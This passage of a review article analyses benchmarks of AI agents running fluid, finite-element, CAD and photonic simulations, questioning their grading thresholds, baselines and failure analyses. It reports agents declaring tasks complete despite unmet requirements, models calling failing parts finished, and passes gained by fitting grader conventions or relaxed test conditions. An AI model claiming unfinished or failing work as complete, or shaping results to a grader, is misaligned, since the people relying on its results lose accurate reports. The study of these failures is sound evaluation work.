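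FoamBench's main set has 110 cases, made by varying the boundary conditions and parameters of 11 tutorials that come with OpenFOAM, such as flow past a cylinder and a dam break. Each prompt describes the geometry, fluid and boundaries, and specifies the solver and time step. Another 16 advanced cases, written by experts, don't resemble any tutorial, and the agent must choose a turbulence model and build the geometry and mesh itself.

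The grader compares the agent's solution with the reference at the final time, using the normalised mean squared error:

NMSE = 100% × Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − ŷ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ y<sub>i</sub>²

where y<sub>i</sub> is the reference value at point i and ŷ<sub>i</sub> the agent's value. A case succeeds if the simulation runs to the end and the NMSE is at most 10%.

This limit is looser than it sounds because the formula squares the errors. If every speed in the agent's solution is 30% too high, the NMSE is 0.3², or 9%, and the case passes. A case could also pass when the agent misses a pocket of still air behind an obstacle. If the pocket fills 5% of the cells and the agent's solution has full-speed flow there, the NMSE is about 5%. Somasekharan and colleagues defend the threshold by citing engineering practice and a sensitivity analysis.

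Their best results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in Foam-Agent, a multi-agent system that retrieves similar example cases, writes the files, runs the solver and reviews the errors. The table gives percentages of the 110 cases.

| Setup with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ran to the end | Correct fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, one attempt | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Foam-Agent without the error review | 37.3 | 20.0 |
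| Foam-Agent without the example cases | 47.3 | 24.5 |
| Complete Foam-Agent | 83.6 | 33.6 |

With the complete system, about 60% of the simulations that finished had the wrong flow. The system got 4 of the 16 advanced cases right. In one advanced case, the agent built the wrong geometry even though the prompt gave the size and position of two square obstacles.

### FEABench: one number from a COMSOL model

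For *FEABench*, Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) adapted 15 problems from COMSOL's tutorial gallery and checked by hand that each description contains everything needed to solve it. The problems range from heat flow to the vibrations of a beam and the price of a stock option. The agent controls COMSOL through API commands instead of the graphical interface. It must define the geometry, materials, physics and mesh, solve the model and export a table with the requested quantity. An LLM judge checks that the table holds the right kind of quantity and not a default value. The number must then be within 10% of the reference.

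FEABench's own COMSOL agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 20 first attempts at each problem and then spent 20 rounds correcting the best ones. COMSOL accepted 88% of its lines of code, but the agent solved none of the problems. It exported a valid quantity for only two, and only one of those was within 10% of the correct value. The correct temperature in that problem is 18.3 °C and the agent reported 20 °C, a COMSOL default that the judge should have rejected. The answer met the 10% rule because the error is 9.3% in Celsius. In kelvin it would be below 1%.

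The models had the most trouble with the commands that define the physics. Step-by-step instructions didn't reliably help, and Mudur and colleagues suggest that the models copied them too literally. For example, an instruction might call for a "Heat Transfer in Solids" interface when the valid name in code is `HeatTransfer`. Listing the valid names in the prompt worked better, raising the share of interfaces in the model's code that really exist from 54% to 100%.

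Mudur and colleagues also gave the problems to SWE-agent, a general software-engineering agent, which wrote its own solvers in Python instead of using COMSOL. It computed a valid quantity for 11 problems and came within 10% of the correct answer on four.

### General harnesses on both benchmarks

Foam-Agent is one of many specialised systems that split the work among a planner, a writer, a runner and a reviewer. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (CAE is computer-aided engineering), Shi and Zhang (September 2026) tested whether such designs still help now that general coding harnesses can run programs and repair errors themselves. They ran four models in four general harnesses and compared the results with the specialised systems' published scores. The table gives the number of cases passed.

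| System | FoamBench (110 cases) | FEABench (15 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised system, as published | 97 (88.2%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 106 (96.4%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 102 (92.7%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4, CodeWhale | 98 (89.1%) | 3 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, OpenCode | 85 (77.3%) | 3 (20.0%) |

Four smaller benchmarks mostly check only whether a simulation runs and converges. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 54 of their cases, and the specialised systems had passed 53. Shi and Zhang conclude that a single agent in a general harness matches or beats the specialised systems.

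That conclusion depends on published baselines that Shi and Zhang did not rerun. They write that a FoamBench case counts only if its fields are close enough to the reference, and they take the 88.2% from the Foam-Agent 2.0 paper. But when Somasekharan and colleagues tested Foam-Agent on the same 110 cases, 83.6% ran to the end and only 33.6% had correct fields. The 88.2% is much closer to the 83.6%, so it may also be the share of cases that ran to the end. In that case, the general harness's lead on correct fields would be far larger than eight points.

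The FEABench baseline of 5 out of 15 is also doubtful, because it does not appear in the main text of Mudur and colleagues' paper. Their COMSOL agent passed one problem at the default temperature, and the closest figure is the four problems SWE-agent passed in Python. If the right baseline is one, the two best general harnesses did clearly better than the specialised agent, although Shi and Zhang report a tie.

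Even a larger lead would not show that specialised designs are useless, because the models also differ, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are much older than Claude Opus 4.6. Shi and Zhang acknowledge this and leave a rerun with the same model to future work. In AutoMat, Huang and colleagues used the same model for both agents, and their purpose-built agent did no better overall than Claude Code.

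Every number in Shi and Zhang's study comes from a single run. Each FEABench problem is worth 6.7 points, and they base their numerical claims on FoamBench alone.

### What the tutorials contributed

Shi and Zhang next varied Claude Opus 4.6's access to tutorials. In one condition it had none, in another it had a list of tutorial cases it could open, and in the third it had to read the relevant case before writing anything. Besides FoamBench, they tested it on 45 problems from SimBench, which is based on the physics engine PyChrono, and the 12 problems of MCP-SIM, which uses the finite element library FEniCS.

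| Benchmark | No tutorials | Tutorials optional | Tutorials required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoamBench | 89 of 110 (80.9%) | 102 (92.7%) | 106 (96.4%) |
| SimBench | 22 of 45 (48.9%) | 22 (48.9%) | 25 (55.6%) |
| MCP-SIM | 12 of 12 | 12 | 12 |

The 15.5-point gain on FoamBench is the largest that Shi and Zhang attribute to any added input, and they advise engineers to focus on supplying such knowledge. The advice fits Liu and colleagues' finding that better documentation more than doubled GPT-4o's score on pymatgen problems. However, FoamBench is an unusually favourable test for tutorials, since its 110 cases are OpenFOAM tutorials with changed parameters. The prompt has the agent find the most similar tutorial, read every file in it and change only what the request names, which is close to how Somasekharan and colleagues made the cases. The 16 advanced cases would show whether tutorials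 also help with an unfamiliar geometry, but Shi and Zhang don't report results on them.

The prompt runs to several pages of OpenFOAM advice, which also undermines the description of the baseline as free of simulation-specific scaffolding. One warning concerns flows with a stated inlet pressure. Fixing that pressure when the inlet velocity and outlet pressure are already fixed over-constrains the problem and prevents convergence. Each of the three settings is valid alone, so this is a specification error that an experienced engineer would know to avoid. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep a water depth of 0.009 m in a "bump region", which appears to refer to one of the 11 tutorials behind the benchmark, a shallow-water flow over a square bump. Shi and Zhang admit that their prompt contains engineering judgment but call it small and solver-agnostic, a description that doesn't fit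 the FoamBench version.

### Reflection and repair

Many specialised systems use scripted reflection, which means instructing the model to criticise its own work before running it. When Shi and Zhang added such an instruction to the FoamBench prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 106 cases, the same number as without it. They infer that current models already reflect without being told to.

The experiment can't show that, because the ordinary prompt already requires a lot of checking. Before writing any file, the agent must compare the request with the tutorial on dimensions, mesh, boundary types and boundary values, and state every difference. Before saving, it must check that every boundary in the mesh appears in every field file. The extra instruction therefore mostly repeated the prompt, and it could have gained at most four cases.

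The repair experiment limited how often the agent could run an OpenFOAM program:

| Most program calls allowed | Cases passed | Full-success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 79 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 85 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 99 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 106 | 96.4 |

A typical case needs one call to `blockMesh`, which builds the mesh, and another to the solver, so an agent limited to one call can't finish even if its input is perfect. The 0.9% in the first row therefore doesn't measure the quality of the agent's files. The 71.8% in the second row is a better measure of how often the agent got everything right the first time.

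Repair probably accounts for only part of the rise from 71.8% to 96.4% that Shi and Zhang credit to it. Some cases need more than two calls even when nothing goes wrong. In a dam break, for instance, the agent has to build the mesh, run `setFields` to put the water in its starting position and then run the solver. The table doesn't distinguish these necessary calls from repair rounds. Shi and Zhang also write that the success rate levels off at ten calls, but it was still rising between five and ten, and they tested no larger budget.

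### How the remaining cases failed

In most of the real failures, the agent set up a complete case, but the solver diverged or the results didn't meet the benchmark's criterion. In others, the agent ran out of calls while still making repairs, or didn't know enough about the solver to choose its settings.

Shi and Zhang also found that some agents copied every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the request only implied. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it tells the agent to keep every tutorial value that the request doesn't explicitly name. The same rule probably prevents other errors, because agents tend to change reference constants that were already right. Shi and Zhang give no counts for these failure types, so it isn't clear whether the rule helped more than it hurt.

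In some configurations on FoamBench, an LLM judge's rating of whether the case had run was about 20 points higher than the share of cases with correct fields. These must be weaker configurations if, as Shi and Zhang say, the best one produced correct fields in 96.4% of cases, because its gap could be at most 3.6 points. Somasekharan and colleagues had found a 50-point gap for Foam-Agent in 2025. Shi and Zhang recommend that benchmarks report separately whether the code runs, whether it meets the benchmark's criterion and whether the result is physically valid.

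### Fourteen OpenFOAM tasks with stricter checks

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, has a much stricter test of the solution itself. Its 146 tasks cover software from chemistry to medical imaging, and 14 of them use OpenFOAM. The agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, though in OpenFOAM it mostly types into a terminal. Each task supplies a coarse and a fine mesh, and the agent must deliver the converged solution on both as tables of numbers. Four checks, called gates, decide the score:

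- **Format.** Every row must match a mesh cell, and the values need at least eight significant digits.
- **Convergence.** The grader restarts its own solver from the agent's solution, which should no longer change.
- **Physical quantities.** The grader computes quantities from both solutions. They must converge from the coarse mesh to the fine one and lie within a reference band.
- **Shortcuts.** The grader looks for substitutes, such as a fine solution interpolated from the coarse one.

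A run that passes all four gates scores 1. Any other run scores 0.0625 for each gate it passes, for a maximum of 0.1875.

Twelve models attempted each task once, with a limit of 100 steps and three hours. They passed 77 of the 168 runs, or 46%. The benchmark also has 14 tasks in Ansys Fluent, a commercial fluid dynamics program, and the models passed 66 of 168 runs on those.

| Model | OpenFOAM, passed of 14 | Fluent, passed of 14 |
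| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen-CUA | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0 | 0 |

The zero scores on Fluent came mostly from agents clicking in the wrong place. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave screen coordinates on a different scale from the one in its instructions and seldom got past the program's opening window.

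In 49 of the 91 failed OpenFOAM runs, the solver never completed an iteration on at least one of the meshes. None of these failures came from the four strongest models. In 20 others, the solver ran with a setting that contradicted the task. Most of these agents described the right physics in their replies but then entered something else in the input file. In eight of the 20, changing one word or line in the agent's own files turned the failure into a full pass. For instance, Kimi K3 wrote `linearUpwindV`, a numerical scheme that the task explicitly excluded. It printed the file six times near the end of the run without correcting the word.

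Another 18 agents had a correct case but stopped the solver too early, ran out of time or spoiled the solution while exporting it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a turbulent channel flow correctly on both meshes but exported the results with a converter that prints six digits, although the task required eight. It confirmed that the number of rows and the column headings were correct. It also computed the average velocity, which differed from the prescribed value in the eighth digit, but declared the task complete with 59 steps left. The run scored 0.125 for failing this formal requirement, although six digits are enough for most engineering purposes. On a different task, the same model noticed that the converter was reducing the precision, read OpenFOAM's own files instead and scored 1.

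Agents in the successful runs typically had a solver working by step 7. Among the failed runs in which an agent launched a solver, the median was step 14. Agents opened the tutorial folder about as often in successful runs (46%) as in failed ones (52%). This is weak evidence against Shi and Zhang's finding, since the groups mix strong and weak models and the tasks prescribe many of the settings, but it suggests that their 15.5-point gain may not carry over to other OpenFOAM work.

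Checking actual values saved at least one run. In a simulation of flow between rotating cylinders, Kimi K3 compared the pressure at a reference point on the coarse and fine meshes and found that it had left the coarse mesh's cell number in the fine case. It reran the fine case and exported the result again at step 96 of 100.

### A drag of zero

One of the Fluent tasks gives the clearest example of an implausible value exposing a wrong setup. The agent receives a finished simulation of flow around a cylinder and has to report the drag. It must then run an adjoint solver, which calculates how the drag would respond to small changes in shape, and report how many iterations the solver takes to converge. To run the solver, the agent defines an "observable", the force on the cylinder's wall. The dialog lists the wall but doesn't select it, and if the agent doesn't select it either, the force is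 0 N. Fluent then reports that the adjoint has converged after one iteration, with no error message.

Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed to select the wall. Kimi K3 evaluated the observable, got 0 N and concluded that "the wall zone wasn't actually selected". It reopened the dialog, selected the wall and got 1,271.7444 N, which matched the drag stored in the original simulation. Its adjoint converged after 27 iterations, the correct answer.

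GPT-5.6 Terra also saw 0 N and called it "not a credible total cylinder drag". Although the screen showed that the wall was not selected, it concluded that the observable was set up correctly and that the flow data must be wrong. It recomputed the stored drag, got 1,271.7444 N again, and started the adjoint without resolving the contradiction. The adjoint stopped after one iteration, and Terra reported 1. It scored 0.33 for the correct drag. GPT-5.6 Luna never evaluated its observable and reported 2.

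Seven of the 11 Fluent runs that failed because of a wrong method or a failed self-check displayed a physically implausible number, and none of these agents found the error behind it. That count excludes agents that corrected themselves, as Kimi K3 did, because their runs could still pass. GPT-5.6 Luna got a peak velocity of 16.2 m/s in a channel with an inlet velocity of 1 m/s and divided the result by ten. All five agents that passed the cylinder task evaluated the drag observable before they ran the adjoint.

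## Designing parts and devices that must pass a simulation: Hephaestus-CCX and HALO

A grader can check the drag on the cylinder in the Fluent task against one correct value, but a design task has no such value. Many different brackets can hold the same load, and comparing each one with a single reference bracket would reject most of the good ones. Design benchmarks therefore simulate the agent's design and check the result against stated requirements.

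EngDesign applied this idea across nine engineering fields, from structures and control systems to analog circuits. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a controller for the temperature of a stirred tank, where infinitely many designs meet the same specification. Each of the 101 tasks has a 100-point rubric, and a design passes only if it meets every requirement. The best model, o3, passed 34% of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks it reached almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback from the grader, but no model passed any analog circuit task. Guo and colleagues sorted failures of three models by hand. Missing knowledge of the field and violated constraints made up more than half of the errors, and arithmetic slips at most 9%. These models are now old, and they only wrote answers, while the grader ran the simulations.

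Hephaestus-CCX, from May 2026, applies the same kind of grading to mechanical parts designed by agents. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, drew 50 engineering briefs from patents, supplier datasheets, standards and student competitions. Twenty ask for a single part and 30 for an assembly. The agent writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for computer-aided design (CAD), and exports the design as a STEP file, a standard exchange format. Unlike in FEABench, the agent does not set up the finite element analysis.

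### From a brief to a load check

One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, built from steel tubing 25.4 mm across with a 3.05 mm wall. The frame needs gussets at the joints, tabs for the suspension and mounts for the engine. It must survive impacts, a rollover and a 3.5 G bump at a wheel hub. Son and colleagues turned this text into six requirements and published four as representative:

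| Requirement | Limit | Load cases | Source of the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer diameter of the main tubes | 25.4 mm | None | Geometry |
| Highest stress in the tubes | At most 246.7 MPa | All four | Static analysis |
| Movement at the driver's helmet | At most 25 mm | First and fourth | Static analysis |
| Buckling load factor | At least 1.5 | Fourth (rollover) | Buckling analysis |

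The agent labels the faces where the frame is held and loaded. The grading program meshes the solid, inserts the mesh and the labelled faces into a prepared analysis file, and runs CalculiX, an open-source finite element program. The grading program then reads the stresses, movements and buckling factors from the output and compares them with the limits.

The stress and buckling checks catch different faults. The stress limit is probably the yield strength of the steel, about 370 MPa, divided by a safety factor of 1.5. Buckling depends on length as well. A straight tube whose ends can turn freely buckles at a force of

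F = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures how the cross-section resists bending and L is the unsupported length. For one metre of this tubing, F is about 28 kN. The tube would reach the stress limit only at about 53 kN of pure compression, so a long unbraced tube can pass the stress check and still fail in a rollover. A brace halfway along quadruples F, and the stress limit then becomes the tighter one. CalculiX does the equivalent calculation for the whole frame.

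Partial credit here is the share of requirements met, so it can count the same result twice when requirements overlap. Another published brief, for a titanium jet-engine bracket, has five requirements. One limits the stress to 633 MPa and another limits it to 748 MPa, so any bracket that meets the first also meets the second.

### What finite element feedback changed

Son and colleagues ran four models at two reasoning settings each, the GPT models in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. The agents then received a report of the failed requirements and one chance to revise each design, and one of the 400 revised designs passed. The table shows the average partial credit, in percent, at the reasoning setting named "xhigh" in both harnesses.

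| Model | Single parts, first attempt | Single parts, after repair | Assemblies, first attempt | Assemblies, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9 | 39.4 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.6 | 38.0 | 9.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 6.6 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 11.8 | 23.4 |

One repair round raised partial credit by 13.4 points on average. Opus 4.7 had the best first attempts at single parts but did not improve on them after feedback, so designing well and repairing well seem to be separate abilities. Each combination ran only once.

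In a longer experiment, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief. It passed 9 of the 50 and averaged 60.5% partial credit, and it took 68 minutes of model time per brief. Son and colleagues compare the 60.5% with the model's 38.8% after the single repair round in the short experiment, where its first attempts had averaged about 16%.

The extra attempts don't explain the whole rise, because the agent also had more help during the long run. It could use a planning template, and from the second attempt it received images of its part from 21 angles. After the sixth attempt, the reports also included the gap to each requirement and the load case or labelled face involved. The score jumped when the images arrived and again when the reports became more detailed.

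Results with the planning template also show that shape and function are only loosely connected. The template raised the GPT models' overlap scores by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale on two other benchmarks, which compare the part with a reference shape, but it raised their partial credit on Hephaestus-CCX by only 0.3 of a percentage point.

Son and colleagues examined what had changed in the nine designs that passed:

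- **A better structure (3 designs).** A steel column that was too slender became a braced box of four chords, which carried the load and stayed under the weight limit.
- **A simpler shape (2 designs).** A detailed projectile launcher, which had failed on stress and could not be meshed reliably, became a single plain body.
- **Missing labels (3 designs).** An artificial leg's tube and two building structures already had mostly sound physics. They failed because the agent had not supplied the names or mass values that the grading program looked for.
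- **A wrong mass (1 design).** A spacecraft panel kept its outline, but its weight per square metre fell from about 70 kg to 4.2 kg once the agent represented it as a lightweight sandwich.

A third of the passes thus came mostly from learning the grader's conventions, and some of the zeros among the 400 first attempts probably came from not knowing them. Son and colleagues defend showing agents the failed requirements, since engineers also know their targets from the start. That argument applies better to a stress limit than to the name of the field a program reads the mass from. The launcher task has the opposite problem, because meeting its limits on stress and barrel movement doesn't show that the plain body still works as a launcher.

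### Parts that look right

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured how much a check of appearance or validity would miss. In August 2026, eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each wrote one CadQuery program for each of 300 parts, with no retries. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid. Only 432 of those also met the engineering requirements, which covered dimensions, hole counts and simple manufacturing rules such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm.

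A part can also be correct only at the requested size. Singh and colleagues changed one named dimension in each program and rebuilt the part. In one program, the radius of a flange also controlled the base of a cone and the bolt-hole circle. The solver ran every version without an error, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part.

For 164 of the parts, CalculiX then compared the generated part with the reference under the same load. The solver failed in 5 of 1,809 attempts. Another 573 attempts failed before the solver started, because the part could not be meshed or the loads could not be placed, and 554 solved but broke a limit or disagreed with the reference. The 554 figure overstates the number of bad parts because the comparison penalizes differences in either direction, so a part with half the reference stress scores as badly as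 one with twice the stress. That makes sense for copying a specified part, but it ties the grade to a single reference answer, which design grading is meant to avoid.

Requirements written in words pose a different problem because they can be ambiguous. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had a practising engineer regrade 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts. The engineer's verdicts differed from the program's on 14 parts, and ten of those differences came from one L-shaped bracket whose description allowed a base depth of either 40 or 48 mm.

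The same experiment measured how often agents deliver a wrong part as finished. Four models built 13 parts three times each. When they answered in one attempt, 14.1% of the results were valid solids that the model called done but that failed a check. The rate fell to 3.2% when the agent had to see measurements of its final part before it could claim completion. It was 9% (14 of 156) when the agent had the same measurements but an older, looser completion rule, so more than half of the improvement came from enforcing the check.

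### Mechanisms that must work more than once

Static load tests can't show whether a latch catches or a clock strikes. FunCADBench (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, *Can It Actually Work?*, October 2026) has 46 tasks, ranging from a toolbox and a ballpoint pen to an alarm clock and a coin sorter. Each task fixes the required behaviour but not the mechanism. An alarm clock may run on a falling weight or a wound spring, so one test script would not fit both. Each task therefore has a template of operations, measurements and pass criteria, and a separate testing agent works out which part of the delivered design to push, load and measure. The simulator moves the parts as rigid bodies, and another check looks for overlapping parts.

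Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave the designing agent different amounts of support and counted how many of the 46 tasks it passed:

| Support for the designing agent | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every function, with pass or fail as the only feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Tests of every function, with detailed feedback | 22 | 19 |
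| The same, but no images for the designer | 20 | 18 |

Agents that had only a simulator chose their own tests, which were incomplete. Astra simulated its clock's timekeeping for ten minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence. In the clock it delivered, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever.

Testing the full sequence exposed a different fault in a gripper designed by Claude Fable 5.1. The gripper held its test block under load and released it, but the block then tipped over, so the second grasp closed on nothing and measured 0 N instead of the required 10 N. Fable widened the pads and the block's support and lowered the force on the control. The second grasp then reached 14.4 N.

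The increase from 8 to 22 tasks probably overstates the benefit of better testing elsewhere, because the detailed feedback uses the same templates as the final evaluation. The rules also let the designer adjust some operating conditions. In one run, a windscreen wiper failed its first evaluation and passed the next with unchanged geometry, after the designer asked for gentler motor control and a longer observation time. The harness records these changes, but a pass applies only to the final conditions. Astra's score of zero with pass-or-fail feedback includes runs in which it stopped early and delivered unfinished work.

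### HALO: three ways to run a design loop

Nanophotonic devices steer or filter light with patterns smaller than its wavelength, such as a grid of tiny pillars whose width determines which colours pass through. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark of 52 such design tasks. Twenty come from earlier projects in the researchers' laboratory, 21 from published devices, and 11 are looser versions of the published ones. The benchmark simulates each design with rigorous coupled-wave analysis, which calculates how light passes through a repeating pattern. The agent may revise its design for up to five rounds within an hour.

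The experiment compares three arrangements with the same models:

- **Fixed workflow.** The model fills in a structured form with the geometry, materials, light source and quantities to vary. Ordinary code checks the form and runs the simulation, and the model has no other choices to make.
- **Agent with structured tools.** The agent can read and write files, keep notes and choose its next action, but it must still submit the same form to the simulator.
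- **Coding agent.** The agent writes and runs its own simulation code.

The table gives the number of tasks passed out of 52, calculated from the published rates. The percentage in brackets is the average that Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report, which weights the three groups of tasks equally.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured tools | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (69.1) | 37 (68.9) | 43 (79.8) |
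| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 (65.4) | 35 (65.6) | 36 (68.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 (56.0) | 27 (49.8) | 30 (54.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 (60.5) | 21 (37.0) | 18 (33.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 (50.1) | 7 (11.6) | 18 (32.3) |

Across all five models, the fixed workflow passed the most tasks, 160 of 260, compared with 145 for the coding agent and 127 for the agent with structured tools. It also used by far the fewest tokens. With Sonnet 4.6, it used about 314,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.37 million for the coding agent.

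### How the 348 failures divide

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues gave each failed case one label, for the problem that finally stopped it:

| Cause | Fixed workflow | Structured tools | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran out of time or evaluation incomplete | 29 (29.0%) | 34 (25.6%) | 33 (28.7%) |
| Wrong or missing file or path | 0 | 1 (0.8%) | 21 (18.3%) |
| Code, tool or interface error | 0 | 0 | 29 (25.2%) |
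| Simulator error | 34 (34.0%) | 16 (12.0%) | 13 (11.3%) |
| Missing or invalid result | 4 (4.0%) | 38 (28.6%) | 13 (11.3%) |
| Wrong set-up or range of values | 9 (9.0%) | 25 (18.8%) | 0 |
| Design target not met | 24 (24.0%) | 19 (14.3%) | 6 (5.2%) |
| Total | 100 | 133 | 115 |

File and code errors account for 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures and for only one failure elsewhere. The agent with structured tools most often ended without a usable result. Like the coding agent, it had to manage its own files and steps, but it could not write code to work around the limits of those tools.

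A run that stops on a code error is labelled a code error even if its physics was also wrong, so the zero for wrong set-ups doesn't show that coding agents always set up the physics correctly. The models did interpret the requests accurately. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues had six models fill in the form once, without feedback, five got more than 95% of it right on average and the sixth got 93%. Most of the difficulty came later, in running and revising the design.

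### Why the coding agent did best with a strong model

Sonnet 4.6 passed five more tasks as a coding agent than in the fixed workflow. It passed 18 of the 21 tasks from published devices, up from 14, and 7 of the 11 open-ended tasks, up from 5, but 18 of the laboratory's own 20 tasks, down from 19. The laboratory's tasks come from designs already simulated in this workflow or a compatible one, so the form can presumably describe them. A published device may need a shape or a calculation that the form has no field for, which an agent can add by writing code.

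That freedom helps only if the model can keep its own software working. The two Gemini 2.5 models account for 68 of the coding agent's 115 failures and Sonnet for 9, so the large share of file and code errors is mainly due to weaker models.

Each case ran once, so a lead of five tasks could shrink in a rerun. The model that designs the device also writes a new grading script for each run, so two arrangements may have faced different tests on the same task. Optics experts checked the written notes that explain each verdict, but this is a weaker safeguard than a fixed grader.

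Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also gave an agent records of earlier failed attempts on 16 tasks that it had previously solved only after several rounds. It then solved ten of the tasks in the first round. Some would probably have gone better in a second run even without the records, because the researchers chose tasks on which the first round had failed. They did not rerun the tasks without the records to see how many.

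### Photonic design with an independent grader

*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) removes the grading problem by rebuilding and simulating each submission in a separate container that the agent can't inspect. Its 26 tasks involve photonic chips and devices, many with coupled optical, electrical and thermal effects. The agent develops its own design in 16 tasks and reconstructs a published device in the other ten. To pass, a design must be valid and reach at least 95% of every performance target.

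GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best pass rate among 11 combinations of model and harness, at 19.2% (5 of 26 tasks). Astra delivered a valid design on all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met their targets. The grader alone doesn't explain the gap to HALO's 79.8%, because these tasks are also larger, with up to 6,000 separate holes to place or 180 heaters to set together.

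More time and test simulations helped GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker model, only a little. When Momeni and colleagues raised its time limit from two hours to four and its test simulations from 40 to 60, its valid designs on the 16 open-ended tasks rose from three to six. In one of the model's runs, the agent found a sign error in its own design and calculated the corrected values, but then continued with the old, uncorrected code.

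## How failures add up over a chain of steps: Paimon and SciAgentGym

The PhysDesignBench agent found its own sign error and then carried on with the old code. One bad step like this can undo the good ones around it, and a longer workflow has more places for it to happen. Two studies from 2026 measured how quickly success falls as the number of steps grows, one on a single simulation workflow and the other on chains of small scientific tools.

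### The product of the pass rates

Suppose a run ends at the first stage it fails. The conditional pass rate of a stage, p, is the share of runs that pass it among those that reach it. The share of runs that pass all n stages is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The chance that a run passes every stage is the product of the stage pass rates, each measured among the runs that reached that stage. If 100 runs start, 90 pass the first stage and 81 of those pass the second, the chance of passing both is 90/100 × 81/90 = 81/100. At 90% per stage, a run has a 59% chance of passing five stages and a 12% chance of passing twenty. At 99% per stage, the chance of passing twenty is 82%.

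The formula is always true in this form because the rates come from the chain itself. In MDGYM, for example, half of Claude Opus 4.8's LAMMPS runs that completed initialization failed before the end of production. The formula can mispredict a chain's pass rate when someone multiplies pass rates measured on separate tasks.

One reason is repair. Say an agent gets a step right 90% of the time, notices a failure with probability d, and then tries once more with the same chance of success. Its pass rate for the step becomes

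0.9 + 0.1 × d × 0.9

An agent that notices every failure passes 99% of steps and 95% of five-step chains. The pass rate for chains drops to 75% if the agent notices half of its failures, and returns to 59% if it notices none.

The 59% assumes that the steps fail independently, but errors may be correlated. If one misreading of the request causes every failure, the same tenth of the runs fails at each step, and the chain succeeds 90% of the time. If failures never coincide, each of the five steps removes a different tenth of the runs, and only 50% succeed.

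Finally, an early error may not affect the final answer. If half of the failed steps have no effect on it, each step effectively succeeds 95% of the time, and the five-step chain succeeds 77% of the time.

### Paimon: one workflow with five gates

*A Robust Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system of cooperating agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and related models. An orchestrator plans the work and gives each subtask to an executor, an agent that operates one program, such as LAMMPS. The orchestrator follows a procedure written by a specialist, which sets details such as the length of each run.

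The main test is to calculate the diffusion coefficient of lithium ions in a battery electrolyte that contains one of three solvents. It resembles the molten-salt example, but a machine-learned model supplies the forces.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the gate checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Works out the number of molecules, packs them into a box and relaxes the structure | Composition, forces, spacing of the lithium ions, size of the box |
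| Pre-equilibration | Runs at constant pressure with hydrogen atoms as heavy as tritium | The LAMMPS script |
| Equilibration | Restores the normal hydrogen mass and continues | The LAMMPS script |
| Production | Picks the frame closest to the average density and runs at constant volume | The script, and the starting volume to within 0.001% |
| Diffusivity | Fits the mean squared displacement | The coefficient, almost to the last digit |

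The tritium trick saves time because heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, which allows a timestep of 2 femtoseconds instead of 1. The average density doesn't depend on the masses, but diffusion speed does, so the agent must restore the original masses before it measures anything.

A full simulation takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor, too long to repeat hundreds of times. Park and colleagues therefore used gated evaluation. A run that passes a gate continues to the next stage with the stored output of a correct simulation, and a run that fails stops. An LLM checks the scripts, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on all 84 scripts compared.

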